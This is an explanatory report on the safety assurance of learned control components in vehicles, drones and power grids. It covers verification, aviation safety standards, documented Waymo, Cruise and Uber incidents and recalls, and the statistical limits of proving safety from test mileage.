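# Safety of Learned Control in Cars, Drones, Transport Networks and Power Grids

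## What changes when a controller is learned from data?

A controller is a device or program that measures a physical system and acts on it to make it behave as intended. Examples include thermostats, drone autopilots and the equipment that holds a power grid near its rated frequency. For most of the twentieth century, engineers wrote a controller's rules by hand, starting from equations for the physics of the machine. Cars, drones, traffic networks and power grids now also contain learned components, usually neural networks, which get their behaviour from training on data. Data-driven control is a wider term that covers any control whose rule or model of the machine comes from measured data rather than from physical equations alone.

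Engineers turn to learning because some tasks are too hard to specify as rules. Nobody has written rules that let a computer recognise pedestrians in camera images at dusk, yet a network trained on enough labelled images can find most of them. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo, the robotaxi company that began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, reports more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Such mileage can be statistical evidence that a system performs well on average. Whether the system behaves correctly under stated conditions is a separate question, which engineers can sometimes settle by proof.

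### The closed loop and the places where learning enters it

Control works in a cycle. Sensors measure the plant, which is the physical system being controlled, such as a car, drone or grid. A program uses the measurements to estimate the plant's state and choose an action. Motors, brakes or switches carry out the action, and the sensors measure the plant again. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop because each action affects the next measurement. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) describes a quadcopter trying to hold a height of 10 metres. Its barometer gives a noisy reading, a gust pushes it upward, and the controller compares the estimated height with the target and adjusts the throttle. Even if no part is broken, the drone swings above and below 10 metres without settling when the controller corrects too strongly or too weakly.

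In a control loop, a learned component's mistakes affect its later inputs, unlike those of an image classifier tested on a folder of photographs. If a steering network lets the car drift 20 centimetres towards the kerb, the next image shows a view that recordings of competent driving seldom contain, and the network's next output may be worse. Similarly, Waymo regards replaying recorded drives as an insufficient test because the recorded traffic does not react when the car under test swerves or brakes.

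Learning can enter the loop at four places, and each has its counterpart in a car, a drone and a grid.

| | Car | Drone | Power grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (what is the state now?) | Finding pedestrians in camera images | Picking out the gates of a race course | Estimating voltages across a network from a few meters |
| Prediction (what will the surroundings do?) | Whether a cyclist will turn across the lane | The path of another aircraft | Tomorrow's demand and solar output |
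| Control rule (what action follows?) | The path to drive, or the steering command itself | The speed of each motor | When batteries charge and discharge to hold the voltage |
| Model of the plant (how does it respond?) | Grip and steering response on a wet road | Air forces that the physics equations leave out | How voltages react to a change in power flows |

Many systems use learning at several of these places at once. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), its software uses learned models to fuse camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a list of objects, predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. The company also tests its driving software in a learned simulator, and Waymo (2026) has since presented a version that generates artificial camera and lidar images. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further. Axios' *Waymo says there's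 no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes their systems as end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data into steering commands. *SkyDreamer* (2025) presents a similar approach for a racing drone, which goes from segmented camera images to motor commands without a separate estimate of its position.

The choice affects safety work because an engineer can write a requirement about a list of objects ("report every pedestrian within 60 metres"), but an end-to-end network may not contain one. Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end network's decisions are hard to understand and that such networks did not meet its safety bar. It published no test results with this argument, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants would also favour Waymo because of its head start.

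Models of the controlled system get less attention than the networks that steer it, but errors in these models can hide failures. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) describe the drone their Delft University of Technology team used to beat three human champions in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. One network finds the gates in the camera image, and another, with only three layers of 64 neurons, turns the drone's estimated state into motor commands 500 times a second. The team trained the control network in simulation, randomly varying the simulated drone's physical parameters so that the network could handle a real drone that matched none of the simulated versions exactly. Simulated lap times closely predicted real ones, but simulated crash rates were less reliable because the simulator did not accurately model the errors in vision-based position estimates that caused some of the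 real crashes. Learning can also improve the model. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) describes Neural-Fly, a method that adapts to wind after training on a few flight segments and keeps a drone stable in winds above 12 m/s.

### A car, a pedestrian and 35 metres

*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses the example of an automatic braking system with a learned pedestrian detector and a hand-written brake controller. Suppose a car with this system travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and brakes at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, 400/16, or 25 metres. If the detector first picks out a pedestrian in one image but waits half a second for later images to confirm the finding, the car travels another 10 metres before braking and needs 35 metres in total to stop.

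Its makers might now make either of two claims:

- The detector finds 99.9% of the pedestrians in the test set.
- The car stops in time whenever it first detects a standing pedestrian at 35 metres or more.

The 99.9% claim is statistical because it comes from counting cases, whereas the 35-metre claim can be proved. A car with speed v, delay t and deceleration a travels vt + v²/(2a) before it stops. This distance grows with v and t and shrinks as a grows, so it is at most 35 metres for every speed up to 20 m/s, every delay up to half a second and every deceleration of at least 8 m/s². This short calculation covers infinitely many cases, and formal verification does the same for harder systems. It is mathematical proof that a model of a system has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Such proofs often use the reachable set, which is all the states a system can get into from given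 starting states. Here the reachable positions are the 35 metres of road ahead of the car, and the proof shows that the pedestrian is beyond them.

Neither claim is enough alone. A detector could find every pedestrian in the test set, but only at 30 metres. The car would then travel 10 metres during the delay, brake over the remaining 20 and hit the pedestrian at almost 9 m/s, about 32 km/h. The missed 0.1% may also be concentrated where a miss is most dangerous. In an example from *EPSM* (2025), a car approaches a junction and its perception system misses one vehicle, which is coming from the left on a collision course. The F1 score, a common accuracy measure that combines false alarms and misses, still looks good, staying between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout, while a score weighted by danger falls from 0.74 to 0.04 within 28 frames. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous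 Systems* (2025) proposes counting detection time as well, because a late detection leaves fewer possible manoeuvres.

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, assessed accuracy in terms of distance. A simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 miles per hour in some 2,000 combinations of weather, light and obstruction. Five detection networks processed the images, and they passed if their average confidence reached 0.75 before the car came within its stopping distance of 25.55 metres and didn't fall below that level afterwards. Fog and a low sun impaired recognition most, and obstructions delayed it. The networks were general-purpose, with no special training for driving, so the results are better evidence that the method is useful than that any car on the road is unsafe.

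The proof holds in the world only as far as its assumptions do. Vassilev and colleagues give 0.25 as a friction coefficient for wet asphalt. That allows a deceleration of about 2.5 m/s², so the braking distance at 20 m/s grows from 25 metres to about 80, and the car hits the pedestrian even though the algebra is correct. The proof also assumes that the car detects the pedestrian by 35 metres, and to support that the makers have to go back to counting how often it does. Proofs about control loops with a learned component generally depend on premises like this. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that a strong benchmark score for a model does not establish that the whole system behaves correctly, and that a verified property of a model helps only if somebody connects it to what the system has to do.

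### How conventional safety engineering works

The older method is most developed in large aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, describes it. The manufacturer begins with a hazard analysis, which lists the aeroplane's functions, works out what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong, and grades the outcomes by severity. A "major" failure condition may occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, a "hazardous" one about once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" one, with multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aeroplane, about once in a billion. No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is.

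The one-in-a-billion figure comes from rough estimates. In the 1960s the British authorities who certified Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit of one in 10 million for all system failures combined. They assumed that an aeroplane had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion for each. The FAA has kept the figure because the resulting safety in service has been acceptable. But it does not treat the figure as a target for accident rates, and it does not accept a calculation alone where experience indicates that the failure can happen.

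No manufacturer can test for a billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. Engineers reach such low failure rates through redundancy. If each of two channels fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. This holds only if the failures are independent, so engineers also have to look for common causes, such as a shared power supply or the same design error in both channels.

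Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. A programming error is present from the start and takes effect whenever the right conditions arise. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) explains that the aviation guidelines deliberately assign no failure probability to software and call for a rigorous development process instead. Following such a process is a form of assurance, which means producing justified confidence that a system is safe. It relies mainly on tracing. Under DO-178C, the standard for aviation software, developers of the most critical programs must trace every requirement down to code and tests, and every piece of code back up to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) points out that code without a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works.

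A part's integrity level is a grade based on the harm its failure could do. Stricter levels require more demanding tests and reviews and, for hardware, a lower failure rate. Aviation uses levels A to E, with A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. The car standard ISO 26262 uses A to D, with D the strictest, and the general industrial standard IEC 61508 uses 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest.

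In many industries the developer gathers all this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The newer standards for AI and autonomous products, such as ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles and UL 4600, assume the same chain of hazards, requirements, metrics and traceable evidence, according to *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026).

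### Why a trained network does not fit

That chain starts from a written requirement. For the brake controller, the requirement can be full braking within a set number of milliseconds of the signal. "Detect every pedestrian" is just as easy to write, but it doesn't specify who counts as a pedestrian, in what light, or how much of the person a parked van can hide. Those details are mostly implicit in the labelled examples. If the training set contains nobody in a wheelchair, the network may miss wheelchair users without violating the written specification.

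*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) provides a counter-example, neural networks that give collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. A finite lookup table already holds the correct advice for every possible input, and the network merely compresses it. Engineers can compare the network with the table at every entry and store the right answer wherever the network errs, which makes the combined system provably correct for all inputs. No such table exists for camera images of a street. The older method therefore fails more because the specification is missing than because the controller is a neural network.

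Tracing requirements also fails, because training adjusts each weight in a network to reduce the error over all the examples together, and no one can name the requirement that a given weight serves. Draft aviation standards would trace the data instead. Most networks in control loops have stopped learning, and Pai observes that such a network always gives the same output for the same input. A reviewer can reproduce that output exactly and still be unable to link any given weight to a requirement. Zietsman partly blames randomness, which does affect many language models, because they sample their outputs and may give different outputs for the same input.

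A network's errors also differ from hardware faults. A bearing fails at a random moment, whereas a network that misreads a certain image will misread it every time. Pai still defines a failure probability for a network, by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs on which it is wrong. The randomness comes from the inputs the machine encounters, so its failure rate can change when the operator moves it to another city.

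Pai applies this to an aircraft system that warns pilots about No Entry signs at airports. The permitted chance of missing a sign is 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. The system looks at twelve images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six, so Pai derives that the network can miss the sign in up to 10% of single images and still meet the limit. At that rate, the system's chance of missing the sign is about 5 in 100,000, well within the limit. But the calculation assumes that the twelve results are independent. If the network misses dirty signs in all twelve images and finds clean signs in all twelve, a 10% miss rate per image means that it misses 10% of signs, 500 times the limit. Redundancy has the same problem, since two computers running the same network share its errors.

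### Stated conditions and what lies outside them

If the failure rate depends on the surroundings, developers have to specify those surroundings. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. Its developers specify these conditions, such as road types, weather and speeds, in an operational design domain (ODD). Aviation uses the term more narrowly. For Pai, the ODD describes the inputs that the network will receive and should include their probabilities, which are far harder to supply than a list of permitted roads.

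Distribution shift is a difference between the situations met in operation and those in the training data. It is easy to confuse with leaving the ODD, but either can happen without the other. A new kind of electric scooter may appear on streets inside the ODD, and a car may leave its ODD in snow even though its training data included plenty of snow. A map or a rain sensor will often reveal that a car has left its ODD, but no single instrument measures distribution shift.

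A system that cannot continue also needs a fallback state, a condition of acceptable risk that it can move to. For a car this is usually a stop at the roadside, though stopping in a tunnel or a live motorway lane may be worse than driving on. A drone can land if the ground below it is clear and its battery has charge left. Shutting down a power grid causes the harm its operators want to avoid, so the natural fallback is a simpler controller that keeps the power on.

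A person or system has to notice in time that the fallback is needed. Runtime assurance means checking a controller's commands during operation and overriding those that could lead to danger. Waymo's cars have a runtime assurance layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so its reliability needs separate evidence.

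## How do learned components fail in vehicles?

Accident investigators describe what the vehicle did but seldom write that a neural network failed. Manufacturers rarely publish enough of the design for an outsider to tell a network's wrong output from a bad rule in the surrounding code. In the United States, most of the public evidence comes from two agencies. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, which for robotaxis usually mean software updates. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and makes recommendations. NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo gave no cause there in four reports it filed between May 2025 and July 2026. The reports describe the faulty behaviour, sometimes in useful detail, but none mentions a learned component.

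### Conditions unlike the training data

A fleet risks distribution shift whenever its operator sends it somewhere new. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, quotes co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". (An edge case is a rare situation at the limit of what developers planned for.) Pierre Kreitmann, a software director, named construction work and police activity among the things that can differ, and both caused the company trouble within a year.

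In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. The cars did not recognise the signs, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Distribution shift could explain this failure, but Waymo has not said how many such signs its training data contained, and a network can also miss things that its training covered well.

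A car can perceive an unfamiliar situation correctly and still respond badly. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed with NHTSA, describes an empty car that came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. The software detected water that might be impassable, but the car only slowed down and kept going. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) connects the recall with a car that floodwater washed off a road in San Antonio. Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. These restrictions were apparently not enough, because in May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas after its cars entered flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.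 By October, Waymo said it had fixed the problem.

Public records often do not show whether a vehicle failed to detect an object or detected it and responded badly. Between December 2022 and December 2024, Waymo cars hit chains, gates and similar barriers 16 times, without injuries. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected the barriers or how it responded to them, but did not say which applied to which collision.

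### Confident misperception

A network that classifies objects usually has to choose from a fixed list of classes. It computes a raw score z for each class, and its last step divides each class's e^z by the sum of e^z over all classes, giving shares that add up to one. If two classes score 6 and 1, the first gets 99.3%. This number only compares the classes with each other, though people read it as confidence. An object unlike anything in the training data can still get 99% for some class, and a planner that treats this number as confidence will act on that classification.

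A perception system can also cause harm by changing how it classifies an object. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its designers had not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk. The changing labels probably came from a learned classifier, but discarding her earlier positions was an engineering decision. The NTSB identified the probable cause as the inattention of the test driver, who was looking at a phone, rather than either software problem. It also criticised Uber's safety management.

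For comparison, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed in December 2024 with no known learned component involved. They crashed within minutes of each other at the company's test site in Pendleton, Oregon. NTSB investigators found that the lidar had given false altitude readings in the rain, so the flight software treated the drones as being on the ground and cut the motors at roughly 200 feet. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the MK30 lacked the switches that detected ground contact on the previous model. The software acted on one wrong measurement without an independent check, which is dangerous whether or not the software is learned.

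Two more MK30s hit the boom of a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, in October 2025. Amazon designed the MK30 to detect and avoid obstacles, which suggests that the drones failed to detect the boom, but this is an inference. Amazon said its own review found no fault in the drones.

### Errors that grow around the loop

Errors can build up quickly when each one, like a drift towards the kerb, makes the next more likely. Suppose a network has a chance ε of making its first mistake at each step of a drive of T steps. If a mistake doesn't affect later steps, the expected number of wrong steps is εT. In the worst case, the network never recovers, and a mistake at step t makes every step from t to T wrong. The expected number of wrong steps can then approach εT(T + 1)/2, which grows with the square of the drive's length. For a one-minute drive with ten decisions a second and an ε of 1 in 10,000, the first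 formula gives 0.06 wrong steps and the second about 18.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that controllers trained to imitate an expert can show this quadratic growth. A year later, they and Geoffrey Gordon proposed fixing this by letting the network drive, having the expert supply the right action for each situation it reaches, and adding those examples to the training data. Real cars seldom come near the worst case because lane markings and corrections in the training data help the network recover when it drifts.

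The documented robotaxi case closest to this has only two steps, a misclassified collision and an unsuitable fallback. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, then a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise had hired, found that the software misclassified the collision as an impact on the car's side. The car therefore began to pull over, which would have been sensible after a minor bump, and dragged her about 20 feet. In its recall of the collision-detection software, Cruise did not say whether that software was learned.

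### Rules of the road

A car trained on examples of good driving may not learn that a rule can still apply when nothing in view signals it. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports that on 8 May 2026 a Waymo car stopped for an officer who was directing traffic by hand. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with another vehicle. Most human drivers would assume that the order to stop still held. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* also reports that the officer was temporarily obstructed from view, and says the software update was completed on 6 November. Neither account identifies which part of the software discarded the order.

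School buses became the larger problem. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a sign that swings out from the bus's side, is extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the bus's front corner, crossed in front of it near students who were getting off, and drove away along its left side, past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

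Waymo explained this behaviour in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that stop a car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. These features had existed for some time without causing the problem. Then a release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the path, although the law required it to wait.

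Waymo has said elsewhere that it uses learned models for prediction, so a learned component probably contributed. The recall report does not say so, and engineers may have written by hand the rule that gave clearing the way priority over staying put. The remedy removed that priority.

Waymo sent the update to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. It linked 12 citations to the defect, the last from 14 November. The school districts had counted more incidents: 20 in Austin and six in Atlanta by early December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo's explanation covers only part of what the districts recorded. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin district, told School Transportation News that Waymo cars treated a bus like a stop sign and that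 some did not stop at all, which sounds like a different fault.

According to The Robot Report, lawyers for Austin's school district wrote that one car had passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. They also listed five incidents in November, after Waymo had assured the district of a fix. The update was still spreading through the fleet that month, so some of the cars may have had the old software. Waymo said that the update had made its cars better than human drivers in such situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

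The school district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children get on and off buses, and Waymo refused. Philip Koopman, an engineer who writes on autonomous vehicle safety, asks what criteria a company should use to suspend driving once it has proof that its cars are breaking a road rule. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

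### A remote assistant's wrong answer

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants to advise cars when the software is unsure. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence from video evidence. While the Waymo car waited, three cars driven by people passed the bus. The Waymo car's software sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed.

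The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, and its preliminary account does not explain why the assistant answered wrongly. The software evidently had not identified what was ahead, since it sent the assistant a question. But the car had correctly stopped, and it was the assistant, there to catch the software's errors, whose wrong answer ended the stop. A designer could limit the harm from such mistakes by requiring stronger evidence for moving than for waiting, for example a second assistant's agreement before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. A Senate investigation also raised concerns about companies' use of remote assistants, School Bus Fleet reported.

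### When a fix does not hold

By late January, the Austin district had recorded 23 illegal passes and Atlanta nine (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026). The NTSB began investigating another Austin incident, from 25 March (Audacy, *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, 2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the 2025 recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished the update (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

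Repeated incidents alone do not prove that the update failed to work as Waymo designed it. The update changed how the software ranks two duties, but on 12 January the car left because of a wrong answer, which no such change could have prevented. One kind of violation can have several causes, and fixing one leaves the others. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA is therefore trying to identify what caused the later incidents. Waymo's reply is also hard to assess, because schools close in summer and a count of citations means little without the number of buses that the cars met.

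The freeway case followed a similar course. After the six events in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of planned closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. It suspended freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight against other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also let remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered a zone.

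Waymo's cars began returning to freeways on 25 June according to the recall report, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July. Waymo added freeways in Austin in September. Its cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to the company's next recall documents, cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police slow all lanes together. The car went briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Three more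 closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the new incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions. To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other such situations. The company replied that the Route 101 encounters had involved no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in all its other markets but continued tests with people behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall for closed lanes, this time without a finished remedy.

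California's finding shows that the June measures did not prevent further incursions. The reason is not public. The software may have learned, or been given by its engineers, too narrow a description of the April and May closures, and so failed to recognize a different arrangement of cones and trucks. It may also still have balanced the hazards wrongly. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system, whereas the November recall covers the fifth and sixth, so some of the cars in the later incursions may not have had the software that Waymo repaired in June.

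### One fault in thousands of cars

A defect in shared software can endanger people around every car in a fleet, while a human driver's bad habit endangers only those around one car. Waymo's recall report on its cars' behavior around school buses estimated that all 3,067 cars had the defect, because they ran the same software. NHTSA had opened its investigation after a single media report from Atlanta. Because the cars shared software and were covering about two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that similar incidents had very likely happened already.

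Shared software also makes cars likely to fail together. If seven cars each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of misreading a closure, all seven would misread it about once in 100 trillion tries. If they run identical software and meet the same cones in the same light, the chance that all seven fail may be close to 1 in 100. The record does not show how many Waymo cars passed the closures of 18 May correctly, so nobody outside the company can calculate the correlation. But sending a second robotaxi down the same road adds little independent evidence that the road is open. The two drones that fell at Pendleton had the same weakness.

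A June 2026 CNN analysis found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, including running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic. Waymo called them largely isolated, according to Scripps News, and cited its own figure of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Rare incidents can still share a cause, and if they do, they will recur under the same conditions. Running the same software across a fleet also makes repairs faster. The school-bus update reached every affected car in 12 days, sooner than any authority could retrain 3,000 human drivers.

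### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near her school in Santa Monica, California, just after dropping off a passenger outside the school. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened the federal investigation, and the agency said at first that she had run from behind a double-parked SUV. But NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video, later reported that she had got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and run into the road between that car and the SUV in front. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost at once. She reported minor injuries.

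The NTSB has not determined a cause, and no investigator has reported a fault in a learned component. Waymo said that its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and that the car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. Waymo estimated, using its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Under constant braking, the distance a car covers is proportional to the difference between the squares of its initial and final speeds. With speeds in mph, that difference is 17² − 6², or 253, for the Waymo car and 17² − 14², or 93, for the modelled human, who therefore brakes over little more than a third of the distance. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², the two braking distances differ by about two metres, which a car at 17 mph covers in a quarter of a second. Waymo's comparison therefore depends on a small difference in when braking starts, and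 so on the reaction time its model uses for people.

The comparison also assumes the human starts at the same speed. The speed limit was 25 mph where the car hit the girl, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. Since 15² is 225, less than 253, a car that braked equally hard from the same point at 15 mph would have stopped before reaching her. An attentive person might have driven that slowly past a school at drop-off time, or might have driven at the 25 mph limit. NHTSA is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools at those hours, including their speed.

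## How much can an operating record show about safety?

A single collision, such as the one in Santa Monica, cannot show whether robotaxis are safer than human drivers. That requires counting crashes over many miles and comparing the rate with that of people driving in similar places. How much the count can show depends mainly on how rare the crashes are.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal failure in every mile, independently of the other miles. Its chance of driving n miles without a fatal failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−pn). When pn equals 3, this chance is about 5%, and it is lower when pn is larger. So after n miles without a fatal failure, either p is below 3/n or the car has done something it had at most about a 5% chance of doing. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate, and they call this shortcut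 the rule of three.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applies this reasoning to American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet must drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are more frequent, so the same test requires only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

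These distances are minimums because they assume a perfect record. If a fleet's death rate were similar to that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20% would require about 96 recorded deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles. A fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 50 million miles in the spring quarter of 2026, and at that pace 11 billion miles would take about 55 years.

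A large safety advantage is easier to demonstrate than a small one. If robotaxis had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, they would average 0.6 deaths over 275 million miles instead of 3. The chance of no deaths would be e^(−0.6), or 55%, so even such a safe fleet would fail the 275-million-mile test almost half the time.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

An operating record cannot practically show that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, that would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft or 34 years for a fleet of 10,000.

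In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a program that is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few to estimate the probability reliably.

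They also examined a possible shortcut called a reliability growth model. Programmers test a program until it fails, repair the fault, test again, and extrapolate from the improving trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% over six stages of repair. If the trend continued perfectly, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the last of those faults would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

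Systems that receive inputs rarely are an exception, because a computer can test them much faster than they run in use. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's expected test time falls to 1.3 years. A program that schedules a grid's batteries once a day might be testable this way, if the tests included the rare days on which it would fail. Flight controls and cars process ten or more inputs a second, so testing at this speed would save them no time.

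Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, also in 1993, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as a quantity with a probability distribution. Suppose that every rate λ seems equally likely before testing. After t hours without failure, the distribution of λ has the density t·e^(−λt). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over this distribution gives one half, so a billion failure-free hours would justify no more than even odds of surviving the next billion. The industrial standard IEC 61508 also recognises this difficulty, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, although it highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest integrity level.

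### Using evidence from before the road test

These arguments concern testing alone. Developers usually have other evidence before the first driverless mile, such as design reviews, proofs about some components and simulated driving. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the road record, but only if somebody first states how likely each possible failure rate is. Few people could justify a full set of these probabilities, and when a test produces no failures, the result depends heavily on the ones chosen.

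Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring the assessor to state only a few beliefs that they can defend. It then finds the least favourable distribution consistent with those beliefs. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The least favourable distribution puts 90% of the probability at exactly a hundredth of the human rate and the other 10% just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous takes the most failure-free miles to rule out.

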